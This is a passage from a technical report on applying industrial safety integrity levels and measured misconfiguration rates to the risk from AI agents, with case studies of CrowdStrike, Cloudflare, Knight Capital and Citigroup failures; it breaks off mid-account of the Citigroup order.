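Several barriers can together provide the required risk reduction. In one of Lundteigen's examples, a valve closes unexpectedly once a year and pressure builds up in a tank. The plant has to make an accident 1,000 times rarer than that, so an electronic shutdown provides a factor of 100 and a mechanical relief valve a factor of 10. The oxygen deployer could combine a schedule checker that fails on 4% of demands, which needs only SIL 1, with an alarm on each patient's cylinder that fails on 10%. The combined failure rate is again 0.4%, but only if the barriers fail independently. If both rely on the same out-of-date patient list, the rate will be higher.

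### Barriers that act rarely and barriers that act often

IEC 61508 has two scales for failure targets. *Functional Safety in the Process Industry*, a chart from the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, puts the boundary between them at one demand a year. The target for a barrier that acts once a year or less is a probability of failure on demand (PFD), while the target for one that acts more often, or all the time, is a number of dangerous failures per hour.

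| Grade | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces risk | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10 to 100 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 100 to 1,000 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
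| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

Lundteigen notes that some industries rule out SIL 4 because they think it unrealistic to build and run anything that reliable, although many railway signalling functions meet it.

Suppose the deployer expands to a fleet of agents that together produce a dangerous misconfiguration every week. The barrier faces 52 demands a year, so the hourly scale applies. If the barrier breaks, a dangerous error will reach it within about a week, probably before anyone has tested it. Nearly every breakdown therefore leads to harm, so the hazard rate roughly equals the barrier's rate of dangerous failures. The limit of 0.002 a year, divided by 8,760 hours, is 2.3 × 10^-7 per hour, which falls within SIL 2.

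An analyst who kept using the PFD scale would get 0.002 ÷ 52, or about 0.004%, and specify SIL 4. SIL 4 would be far too strict for a barrier that works perfectly until it breaks. But software can also miss errors while it is working normally, because nobody programmed it to recognise them. A checker that misses 0.4% of weekly errors lets through 0.2 a year, or 2.4 × 10^-5 per hour, which is too high a rate even for SIL 1. To stay within 0.002 a year, it could miss only one error in 26,000.

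"SIL 2" can therefore mean one miss in 250 for the single agent and one in 26,000 for the fleet. A rule requiring "a SIL 2 barrier" for agents would have to specify the assumed number of demands.

### Faults that engineers count and faults that they try to prevent

The failure ranges in the table suggest that a SIL is a measurement, but engineers can calculate only part of it. Pepperl+Fuchs define a random failure as one that occurs at a random time because hardware has deteriorated. Since many identical parts wear out at a fairly steady rate, engineers can count these failures and predict them. For a single device that breaks without anyone noticing, the approximate formula is:

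PFD = rate of undetected dangerous failures × time between tests ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because a breakdown happens, on average, halfway between tests. Suppose a hardware fault silently disables the oxygen checker once in ten years. With yearly tests, the PFD is 5%. Monthly tests lower it to 0.42%, just above the target, and weekly tests to 0.1%. A deployer can test its checker every night by feeding it a deliberately wrong schedule, whereas a chemical plant may have to stop production to test a valve.

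Even these hardware calculations depend heavily on assumptions. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a training workshop from an industry group, works through a shutdown system with three pressure sensors and two valves. The first calculation gives a risk reduction factor of 777. A less generous assumption about shared failures lowers it to 717, and also allowing for tests that miss some faults, such as 15% of those in the valves, lowers it to 295. All three results are for the same equipment and count as SIL 2.

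A systematic failure has a definite cause that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, instructions or something similar can remove. Brazendale, an HSE specialist who described a draft of the standard in the 1990s, included "incomplete or erroneous data entry by operators" among the causes, so wrong settings are systematic faults. Duplicating the equipment does not help, because the same wrong setting on two servers makes both fail together. Brazendale called failures of this kind the limiting factor on the safety a system can achieve.

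Since engineers have no reliable failure rate for systematic faults, the standard prescribes ways of working that get stricter at higher SILs. In the tables that Lundteigen reproduces, documenting every step of development is mandatory at all four levels, with low rigour at SIL 1 and 2, medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. Automated checks for error-prone code are "highly recommended" only at SIL 3 and 4, where a company that skips them must explain why. These requirements aim to make systematic faults negligible compared with the target, but nobody measures whether they are. A software barrier with a SIL 2 certificate has met the SIL 2 requirements for development, but no one has necessarily confirmed by observation that it fails on fewer than 1% of demands.

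Even so, a deployer can count misconfigurations as demands on a barrier. A company that changes thousands of settings a year will get some of them wrong, and the share it gets wrong can be fairly steady, as in Chambers' fuel-depot example. The deployer can't use the same statistics for an undiscovered flaw in the barrier, which may not show up until the barrier is needed.

### What the standards require of settings

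Many safety systems are "configured rather than coded", as the chip maker Analog Devices writes on its blog. Its example is a laser scanner that stops a robot when someone comes too close. The same scanner can guard any robot, but someone has to enter the zones for each one. IEC 61508 has an annex on such data-driven systems. According to the IEC contents list, the annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance but no binding requirements.

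The general rules for managing software also cover data. Assessors using The 61508 Association's checklist (2023) check whether a company controls who can alter items, traces each change to a request, and records who approved it and why. The company should also release data formally, as it releases software, and keep master copies for as long as the release is in use. According to Lundteigen's account of change management, changing the value that triggers a shutdown may require returning to the original hazard analysis. In the machinery sector, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021) expanded the requirements on setting parameters.

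Railway and aviation standards treat data more explicitly. The railway software standard EN 50128, which EN 50716 replaced in 2023, has a separate clause for systems that engineers adapt with data, such as a particular station's track layout. The company has to plan how it prepares the data, then verify and test the result for each installation. Aviation's DO-178C uses the term "parameter data item" for a file that changes what software does without changing the program. The file gets the same assurance level as the software that uses it, and the developer has to verify that its values are correct.

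Under the aviation principle, a deployer would check a change to an agent's permissions or instruction file as strictly as a change to its code. This is straightforward for a spending limit, because an engineer can list the permitted values, but no such list exists for an English instruction. Someone can confirm that the right file is in place and that a colleague approved it, but not that every sentence in it will have the intended effect.

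### The limit on what an ungraded system may claim

A company could avoid buying a good barrier by claiming that its agent almost never goes wrong. IEC 61508 restricts such claims. A plant's ordinary control system, which runs the process day to day, can go without a SIL only if the company meets conditions that Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System* summarises from IEC. The company must assume that the control system fails dangerously more than 10^-5 times an hour (about once in eleven years) and show that it does no worse than the assumed rate. The company must also identify every reasonably foreseeable way the control system could fail dangerously, and keep the control system separate from all the safety systems.

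An agent is in the same position as that control system. The single oxygen agent has 0.5 dangerous misconfigurations a year, or 5.7 × 10^-5 an hour, so its deployer may leave it ungraded. If the deployer instead claimed one every fifty years, the barrier would have to reduce the risk only tenfold. But that rate is 2.3 × 10^-6 an hour, which is within SIL 1, so the agent itself would have to meet the SIL 1 requirements.

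The assumed failure rates also add up across a fleet, so a hundred ungraded agents must be assumed to produce at least nine dangerous failures a year. Any barrier that protects against twelve or more such agents is on the hourly scale.

Lundteigen's procedure allows at most a tenfold risk reduction for a control system that helps to stop an accident that began elsewhere, and none if the control system caused the problem. A deployer that tells its agent to double-check its own settings would therefore get no credit for that check. This seems right, since the wrong setting may be in the same file as the instruction to double-check.

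### Grades for cars and aircraft

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL A to D). Engineers choose one based on how badly a failure could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and whether the driver or other people could still avoid the harm. Pepperl+Fuchs' chart includes a similar method for picking a SIL without frequency data, also based partly on whether people can avoid the hazard. Someone whose account an agent empties overnight has no chance to react, so a similar scheme for agents would put much of the harm to third parties in its least avoidable category.

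Aviation has five development assurance levels, from A, for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Koessler and colleagues cite the target for a catastrophic failure, which is one in a billion (10^-9) per flight hour. In their guidance, regulators derive this target from past accident rates. Large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or 10^-7 per flight hour. Regulators then assume that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, so they allow each one a hundredth of that rate.

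The assumption of a hundred failures is arbitrary, but the method would suit agents. A regulator could start with the total harm it will tolerate from a deployer and divide it among the ways the deployer's agents can cause it. The 10^-9 figure has no special relevance to an agent that books deliveries. In aviation, as with a SIL, the level assigned to software determines which development and checking methods it must go through. Regulators don't expect anyone to show by calculation that the software fails only once in a billion hours.

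### Whether a language-model agent can have a SIL

Lundteigen says that the current (2010) edition of IEC 61508 does not permit artificial intelligence. She lists properties that the standard calls for in safety software and that are hard to achieve with a trained model: a correct specification, freedom from built-in design faults, simplicity, and predictable behaviour. The specification is the most basic of these. A model learns what to do from its training data and nobody writes down its full behaviour, so an engineer can't check that the model does everything it should and nothing else.

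*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) identifies two obstacles to applying established safety methods to AI. One is that nobody can quantify the failures of AI models as engineers have for industrial control systems, because the failures are new and vary from one run to the next. The other is that the methods used to assure ordinary software, such as mathematical proof and exhaustive testing, do not carry over to trained models, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

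The objection about numbers is weaker for wrong settings, because a deployer can count them, but the objection about methods is harder to answer. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of attempts to specify and verify what agents do, finds weaknesses at every stage. The first stage, translating English into formal rules, can introduce mistakes. For example, an engineer formalizing the instruction "never leave a patient without oxygen for long" has to decide whether "long" means ten minutes or six hours. A flawless proof based on the wrong choice would still leave the patient in danger.

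Khlaaf proposes borrowing the operational design domain from driverless cars. This is a written description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as motorways in clear weather. A developer would write one for each use of an AI model and assess the risks under those conditions. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. For the oxygen agent, the description might cover the region it serves, the types of equipment and the maximum number of patients.

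A description like this would also make misconfigurations easier to count, since any setting that took the agent outside it would break a stated rule, but it would not provide a failure rate. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that measurements such as the share of an agent's actions that are unsafe could serve as evidence in a safety analysis. These measurements could help estimate how often a barrier has to act, but they would not show that the agent itself qualifies for a SIL.

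Official standards are moving towards allowing some AI. In January 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI that sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop class I under existing safety standards. Class II needs extra methods, and no adequate methods are known for class III. The draft third edition of IEC 61508's first part, whose scope appears in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, covers class I, as well as class II if developers meet the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. BSI's wording for the part on software is less clear and seems to include class III too. An agent built on a large language model would most likely fall into class III today.

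None of this is final. The comment period on Part 3 of TS 22440, which contains examples, closed in April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. Voting on Part 2 of the new IEC 61508 closed on 13 November, according to IEC's timetable. The 61508 Association expects the whole edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). For cars, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes developers using a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, alongside ISO 26262.

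Under the draft, the SIL concept can apply to the hardware that runs AI of any class, so a vendor could advertise SIL 2 hardware for an agent even though the grade does not cover the model. The draft is mainly about harm to people and the environment. It can also be used where a failure would have serious economic consequences, but only to protect equipment or products, so a regulator that applied SILs to lost savings would be extending the standard beyond its stated purpose.

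### Grading the barrier instead of the agent

A deployer can avoid most of these problems by assigning the SIL to the barrier and none to the agent. Chemical plants treat their control systems this way. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the TR 5469 report, covers the same arrangement for AI as one of its three uses, in which a safety function without AI protects equipment under AI control. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project page for the first part of TS 22440, lists it among the subjects for which that document will set requirements.

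A hard limit on order size shows why this works. The barrier compares one number with another and rejects the order if it is too large, so engineers can describe its behaviour completely and test it thoroughly. The hourly scale also removes the need to predict how often the model will fail, so Khlaaf's objection about numbers does not apply to this hazard. If the limit stops every oversized order while it is working, harm can occur only when it breaks. With a failure rate of 2.3 × 10^-7 an hour, harmful events stay within 0.002 a year whether the agent sends a bad order every week or every minute.

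The barrier also has settings that can be wrong. Suppose the firm changes the order limit four times a year and one change in 200 leaves it far too high. The firm would then set a wrong limit 0.02 times a year, ten times the permitted rate of harmful events. If the agents send a dangerous order every week, most wrong limits that last longer than a week will lead to harm. To stay within 0.002 harmful events a year, the firm would have to get no more than one change in 2,000 wrong, or catch nearly all its mistakes before the new limit takes effect. The SIL procedure thus leads back to an allowed misconfiguration rate, but for a single number that changes four times a year instead of 20,000 settings. It is practical to have two people check that number independently.

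The agent must also be unable to alter the barrier, and the two should not read their limits from the same file. IEC's formula holds only if the barrier is adequately independent of what it protects against.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* points out another weakness: a control may block each unsafe action and still leave the task as a whole unsafe. An agent limited to 1,000 shares per order can send 500 such orders, so the firm also needs a limit on the daily total. A barrier can also be too strict. If the oxygen checker cancelled the day's deliveries over every irregularity, it would cause the harm it was meant to prevent. The process-industry version of the standard therefore requires engineers to specify how often a safety function may trigger unnecessarily.

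A barrier can't catch every hazard with a simple rule. A program can easily reject a payment above $10,000, but it can't easily tell whether a $900 payment is going to the right person. A barrier that could judge this would probably need an AI model, which would make it hard to grade for the same reason. The deployer can either remove the agent's power to make such payments or rely on a barrier that misses some errors. With an imperfect barrier, the harm again depends on how often wrong settings occur, so the deployer needs a measured rate.

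## How often people and software misconfigure computer systems

Most published figures on misconfiguration give the share of failures caused by a wrong setting, because researchers usually start by collecting failures. Calculating a misconfiguration rate also requires a count of the settings that people got right, which few organisations keep.

### How many failures come from configuration

*Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* (Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson, 2003) examined 138 user-visible failures at three large internet services. The study relied on the staff's written accounts because staff often filled in the database fields wrongly. Mistakes by operators, the people who run the systems, were the leading cause at two of the services. At all three, more than half of the operator mistakes behind these failures were misconfigurations. Most operator mistakes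 happened during ordinary maintenance.

Two of the services also supplied records of 501 component failures, counting operators as a component, and only 96 of those became noticeable to users. Hardware and software problems were still more common than operator errors, but spare equipment usually hid them. It hid operator errors much less well because operators tend to edit files that control the whole service. In the harm equation, wrong settings stood out because of a high b rather than a high m.

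Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016), in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, searched news stories and companies' own reports for outages at 32 popular services between 2009 and 2015. They found 597, of which 34 involved configuration. Several percentages fit that count:

| 34 configuration outages as a share of | Result |
|---|---|
| All 597 outages | 6% |
| All cause labels (an outage can have several) | 10% |
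| The 242 outages with a known cause | 14% |

Gunawi and colleagues use the 10% figure. If configuration had also caused all 355 unexplained outages, the share would be 65%, so the true share is very uncertain. The configuration category also includes some wrong settings that came from software bugs or failed upgrades.

Newer studies attribute a larger share of incidents to configuration. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) classifies outage reports that Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud published in 2020. Configuration errors were the leading cause, by a wide margin for outages that hit several regions at once, but about 46% of the events had no stated cause. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, analysed severe incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. Configuration accounted for 24.5% of causes, and misconfiguration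 in the narrow sense for 13.1%. Company policy kept the number of incidents secret, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate.

Chen and colleagues also found that people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in the generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. A wrong setting that no monitor detects can stay in force until a customer complains, which prolongs exposure.

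### Why a share is not a rate

To get from one to the other, an analyst needs two more numbers:

configuration failures per change = share × total failures ÷ number of changes

Here are two invented firms that would look identical in any of the studies above.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Outages in a year | 50 | 50 |
| Outages from configuration | 20 | 20 |
| Share | 40% | 40% |
| Setting changes in a year | 2,000 | 200,000 |
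| Configuration outages per change | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

Treating the 40% as an error rate overstates the true rate by a factor of 40 for Firm A and 4,000 for Firm B. The share can also change for reasons unrelated to settings. If Firm A buys better hardware and its other outages fall from 30 to 5, configuration's share doubles to 80%, although the staff make as many mistakes as before.

Even the bottom row of the table measures m × d × b in the harm equation, not the misconfiguration rate m alone. If one in ten wrong settings at Firm B is dangerous and the barriers miss one in 20 of those, its staff get one change in 50 wrong.

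Even a large sample of support cases doesn't show how often customers misconfigure their systems. In *Understanding Customer Problem Troubleshooting from Storage System Logs*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues had 636,108 support cases from 100,000 storage systems, or about 6.4 per system. That figure is useful for planning a help desk, but it doesn't include how many settings the customers got right.

Surveys of firms have the same gap. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a poll of 300 engineering leaders by Undo, a company that sells debugging tools. Of those leaders, 81% had seen an incident linked to AI coding tools within six months. If every change made with those tools carried the same independent risk of causing an incident, that risk would be about 1 in 600 if each firm made 1,000 changes, and about 1 in 60,000 if each made 100,000.

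### Audits of firewalls

A firewall filters traffic between a company's network and the internet, and its settings are a list of rules about what may pass. An auditor can check every rule set against the same list of possible errors, which provides the total needed to calculate an error rate.

*A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) checked 37 corporate firewall rule sets for 12 errors, such as letting any service in from outside. Nine of the 12 errors appeared in more than half the firewalls. The paper's averages for older and newer software versions imply 285 errors out of a possible 444, or 64%.

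That figure describes rule sets that administrators had built up over time, not single changes. The average rule set had 144 rules, so there was about one kind of error for every 19 rules. The companies had also paid for an audit, perhaps because they suspected a problem. Wool counted breaches of industry guidelines as errors without knowing what each company had intended, so some of the settings may have been deliberate.

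Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, repeated the exercise with 84 rule sets from two manufacturers and 36 possible errors. Some 42% of the firewalls let in a Microsoft file-sharing service that internet worms often exploited. In both audits, complicated rule sets had more errors. The later one gives an approximate formula:

number of errors ≈ 8 × log10(complexity) − 10

Complexity here is roughly the length of the configuration. A configuration with a score of 1,000 is predicted to have 14 errors out of 36, and one with a score of 10,000 is predicted to have 22. A deployer could therefore lower its error count by giving each agent its own short configuration instead of having them all share one long file.

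The audits differ on whether newer software versions reduce errors. In the earlier audit, a new version's safer default settings should have removed five errors, but the average number of errors fell only from 9.63 to 7.17. Wool thought this was probably because companies kept their old settings when they upgraded. The later audit found no improvement from one version to the next.

### Human error probabilities

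Nuclear engineers have estimated the chance of a mistake per task, called the human error probability, since long before anyone studied cloud outages. HEART, a widely used method that the British ergonomist Jeremy Williams published in 1986, gives a starting probability for each type of task. Two of these types involve changing the state of a system.

| Type of task in HEART | Chance of error |
|---|---|
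| Changing a system's state in one attempt, without supervision or procedures | 26% |
| Fairly simple task done quickly or with little attention | 9% |
| Routine, well-practised, quick task that needs little skill | 2% |
| Changing a system's state by following procedures, with some checking | 0.3% |

The analyst then adjusts the figure for bad conditions:

adjusted chance = starting chance × [(M − 1) × p + 1]

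M is the largest factor by which a condition can multiply the chance of error, and p is how strongly the condition applies, from 0 to 1. In HEART, M is 11 for a shortage of time. If an engineer follows a procedure under moderate time pressure, with p at 0.4, the factor becomes 5 and the chance of error rises from 0.3% to 1.5%.

Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), written for the US nuclear regulator, also estimates that a person routinely checking work with a written list misses about one error in ten, and without a list about one in five. Many of these figures rest on expert judgement and were intended for control rooms, so they are better for comparing ways of working than for predicting how often a particular cloud team will make mistakes.

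### Infusion pumps and software changes

In hospitals, observers can directly watch people enter settings that can hurt someone else. After a nurse sets the rate at which an infusion pump delivers a drug, they can compare the setting with the prescription.

In *Insights from the sharp end of intravenous medication errors* (2005), Husch and colleagues compared the pump's actual rate with the ordered rate for 426 drugs at an American hospital. The rates differed in 37 cases (8.7%), but the researchers attributed only three (0.7%) to a programming mistake. All 37 would probably count as misconfigurations, since none of those pumps ran as the prescriber intended, and counting them all gives a rate about twelve times higher than counting only programming mistakes.

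Lyons and colleagues later observed 2,008 infusions in English hospitals, in *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* (2018). They found errors in 11.5% of infusions and potentially harmful errors in 1.1%. About one error in ten was therefore potentially harmful, which is a rare measurement of d.

The usual measure for software is the change failure rate, the share of changes to a live system that degrade the service and need a fix. Google's DORA research programme surveys technology workers about it every year. In its 2024 report, the rate was about 5% for the best-performing group and 40% for the worst. The workers estimate these rates themselves. The rates include bugs in new code as well as wrong settings, but leave out wrong settings that nobody noticed.

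Accident reports occasionally count successes as well as failures. Surfing Complexity's *Verizon outage report predictions* quotes the independent review of a September 2025 outage that cut off customers of the Australian phone company Optus from the emergency number. Optus was upgrading 18 firewalls and had completed 15 without trouble before the 16th failed. One failure in 16 is 6%, but with so few upgrades the underlying rate could be below 1% or as high as 30%. Investigators also examined this series only because it ended badly, which makes the rate look worse than it would in a typical series.

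### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon is a security program that runs deep inside Windows to spot attacks. CrowdStrike sends it new detection rules as data files, separately from updates to the program. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed millions of computers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike had added a new type of rule with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare them with. This did no harm at first, because every rule accepted anything in the last field, so the program never read a value for it. One of the July rules required a specific value in that field, so the program tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

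An automatic validator had approved the file. It relied on the rule type's definition, which listed 21 fields, so it could not detect that the program supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's tests had also allowed any value in the last field. Customers could delay new versions of the program on some machines, but the rule files went to everyone at once.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes, the file disabled about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Withdrawing it did not fix machines that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment, affecting passengers and patients, most of whom had probably never heard of CrowdStrike. Some American emergency call centres also lost service.

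Researchers could disagree about whether this was a misconfiguration. The rule contained what its author intended and the fault was in the program, so under the definition above it was a software bug triggered by a configuration file. But a researcher who classifies outages by what changed last would call it a configuration failure.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for roughly a fifth of the world's websites. Its report *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* traces that day's failure to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change gave a routine query access to a second copy of some tables, so the query began producing duplicate entries in a file that helps Cloudflare tell human visitors from bots. The file normally had about 60 entries. It grew past the 200-entry limit of the software on Cloudflare's servers, and the software crashed instead of keeping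 the previous file.

The engineers intended the permissions but not the file, so software produced this misconfiguration. Cloudflare had trusted the file because its own systems generated it. Afterwards the company promised to check such files as strictly as it checks data from customers.

Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually, but the query ran every five minutes, and each new file went to the whole network within minutes. The file was good or bad depending on which part of the database answered, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers first suspected an attack. They stopped the bad files at 14:24, and traffic was mostly back to normal by 14:30, about three hours after the trouble began. Visitors to customers' websites saw error pages, and people could not reach services such as X and ChatGPT.

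Staged rollout, which means sending a change to a few machines first and waiting before going further, failed to prevent two other outages in 2025. Google had introduced new code region by region in May, but nothing in that rollout triggered the faulty part. On 12 June someone added a policy with blank fields, Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and the code crashed everywhere. On 29 October, configuration data for Azure Front Door, Microsoft's service for routing web traffic, passed its health checks because the servers didn't crash until minutes after receiving it.

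### What checks can achieve

The evidence supports rough ranges for people who make settings by hand.

| How someone makes the setting | Wrong settings per opportunity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar change, no procedure | 1 in 10 to 1 in 2 | HEART |
| Routine change, no check | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | HEART, infusion pumps |
| Written procedure and some checking | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | HEART, Chambers' fuel depot |
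| The same, plus an independent checker with a list | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Calculated from the row above |

The last row is the weakest because it depends on the second person catching nine errors in ten even after an earlier check has removed the easy ones. If both people work from the same mistaken document, the second will catch fewer. A regulator should ask for evidence from any deployer that claims a rate below 1 in 1,000 for settings made by hand.

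The table suggests that the previous section's requirement for an order limit, no more than one wrong change in 2,000, is achievable. If one person gets one change in 200 wrong and an independent checker misses a tenth of those errors, one change in 2,000 will still be wrong.

Automatic validation would probably miss more than half of misconfigurations. In *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems*, Yin, Ma and colleagues (2011) examined 546 misconfigurations from a commercial storage system and four open-source programs. Depending on the system, 70.0% to 85.5% were mistakes in a parameter, and 38.1% to 53.7% of those mistakes broke a format or another clear rule. Multiplying the two ranges suggests that a program that checks such rules could catch between 27% and 46% of misconfigurations. Catching that share would lower a misconfiguration rate of 1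 in 200 to between 1 in 270 and 1 in 370.

The remaining errors are harder to catch because the values are legal but wrong. Some conflict with another setting, which a more elaborate checker could detect. In 21.7% to 57.3% of Yin and colleagues' cases, the problem involved configuration outside the system under study, sometimes on another machine. These figures are from 2011. *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World* (2024) covers 823 newer cases and questions whether older classifications and tools still suit modern software. Rule checks work better for a narrow setting such as an order limit.

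Testing the live system, for example by sending an email and checking that it arrives, can catch errors that a rule cannot describe. Oppenheimer and colleagues reviewed 40 failures at one service and judged in hindsight that more of this testing would have prevented or reduced 26 of them, but not the other 14. These failures had several causes besides wrong settings.

Staged rollout does not make a wrong setting less likely, but it limits how many people the setting reaches:

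average share of machines affected = q × s + (1 − q) × 1

Here s is the share of machines in the first group, and q is the chance that someone notices the fault before the change goes further. If s is 1% and q is 90%, a bad change reaches 10.9% of machines on average, about a ninth of what a global release would reach. Perfect detection would reduce that to 1%. Crashes are hard to miss, so if CrowdStrike had released its update to 1% of machines first, it would probably have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

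Companies often start releasing changes in stages only after an accident. In April 2022 a configuration change delayed Gmail messages around the world for 65 minutes. In its report, reproduced in *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026), Google promised to release future changes in stages. The wait between stages has to be long enough for faults to appear, as the Azure outage showed. Staging has to cover data files as well as programs, and for an agent it also has to cover prompts and permissions. The first people to receive a change still bear the full harm of any payment or deletion that nobody can reverse.

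## Configuration errors in automated trading

Financial regulators investigate the worst trading errors and publish detailed accounts of how a firm's safeguards failed to stop a wrong setting. They publish much less about how often wrong settings occur, and their rules set no numerical limit on that rate.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, describes Knight's failure on 1 August 2012 in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

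The fault was in Knight's order router, a program on eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once a customer had all the shares requested. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not retest Power Peg, which now had nothing to stop it.
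3. In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would open on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on.
4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.
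5. On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
6. The market opened at 9:30. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which sent order after order without stopping.
7. While the router was still trading, staff tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven good servers. Power Peg then started on those as well.

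In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million, though reports at the time put the loss at $440 million.

The eighth server was misconfigured because it still ran a version that Knight had meant to replace. Power Peg's missing counter was a software bug, and the disaster would not have happened without both. The staged rollout did not prevent it because orders carrying the flag began to arrive only on 1 August, when all the servers were already in use.

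### The barriers that Knight lacked

| Missing barrier | What Knight had instead |
|---|---|
| A comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it | Checks on orders before they reached the router |
| A price limit on every order | A 9.5% limit that left out orders received before the market opened, including the 212 |
| A firm-wide capital limit that blocked new orders automatically | A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, with no link to order entry |
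| Automatic alerts about the firm's exposure | A monitoring screen that did not display the limits and fell behind in heavy trading |
| A second check of newly installed code | One technician |
| Instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system | Technology staff looking for the fault while the router kept trading |

If the $2 million limit had blocked new orders, it alone would probably have stopped the router almost at once. Knight built up $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second.

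The SEC thinks that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the Knight Capital accident. That is plausible, but it is easier to identify the right check in hindsight. The Kitchen Soap engineering blog post *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) warns against treating the SEC order as a post-mortem. The order establishes which rules Knight broke, but an engineer would also want to know why the staff's decisions seemed sensible to them at the time.

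Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data to quote real prices after a weekend exercise, costing the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight added safeguards to that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

### What the error cost other traders

Knight's trades made up more than half the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10%. The SEC notes that some traders got worse prices as a result and others got better ones. Much of Knight's loss was a gain for whoever traded against it, so adding everyone's gains and losses together would make the harm look small. A regulator that wants to protect third parties should count their losses without subtracting other traders' gains.

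Sağlam, Bogousslavsky and Collin-Dufresne studied the failure's wider market effects in *The Rogue Algorithm and Its Discontents* (2015), published in final form as *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs* (2021). Stocks that Knight bought heavily rose by about 4% during the failure, and those it sold heavily fell by about as much. Both groups also became much harder to trade. Prices and the spread, which is the gap between what buyers offer and what sellers ask, took a day to recover, but large investors such as funds faced higher trading costs for over a week.

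The damage also spread to the options market, where the router had not been trading. An option is a contract to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price, and options dealers need to trade the shares to manage their risk. *Option Spreads and the Uncertain Cost of Equity Liquidity* (Linn and Kapadia, 2019) found that spreads on options in the affected stocks widened by as much as a third.

### Citigroup, May 2022

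On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker tried to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order for $444 billion. Two British regulators later fined the firm a total of £61.6 million over its trading controls. One of them, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), traces the order through Citigroup's systems in its *Final Notice* (2024).

A trader who meant to enter an order for $58 million typed 58 million into the order screen's field for units of a share index instead of its field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the misconfiguration produced a basket worth $444 billion, spread over 349 orders in 13 countries.

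The trader checked the total. The software should have multiplied the units by the previous day's index price, but the price feed was down, so it used −1 instead. It displayed −58,000,000, and the trader mistook this for the expected $58 million.

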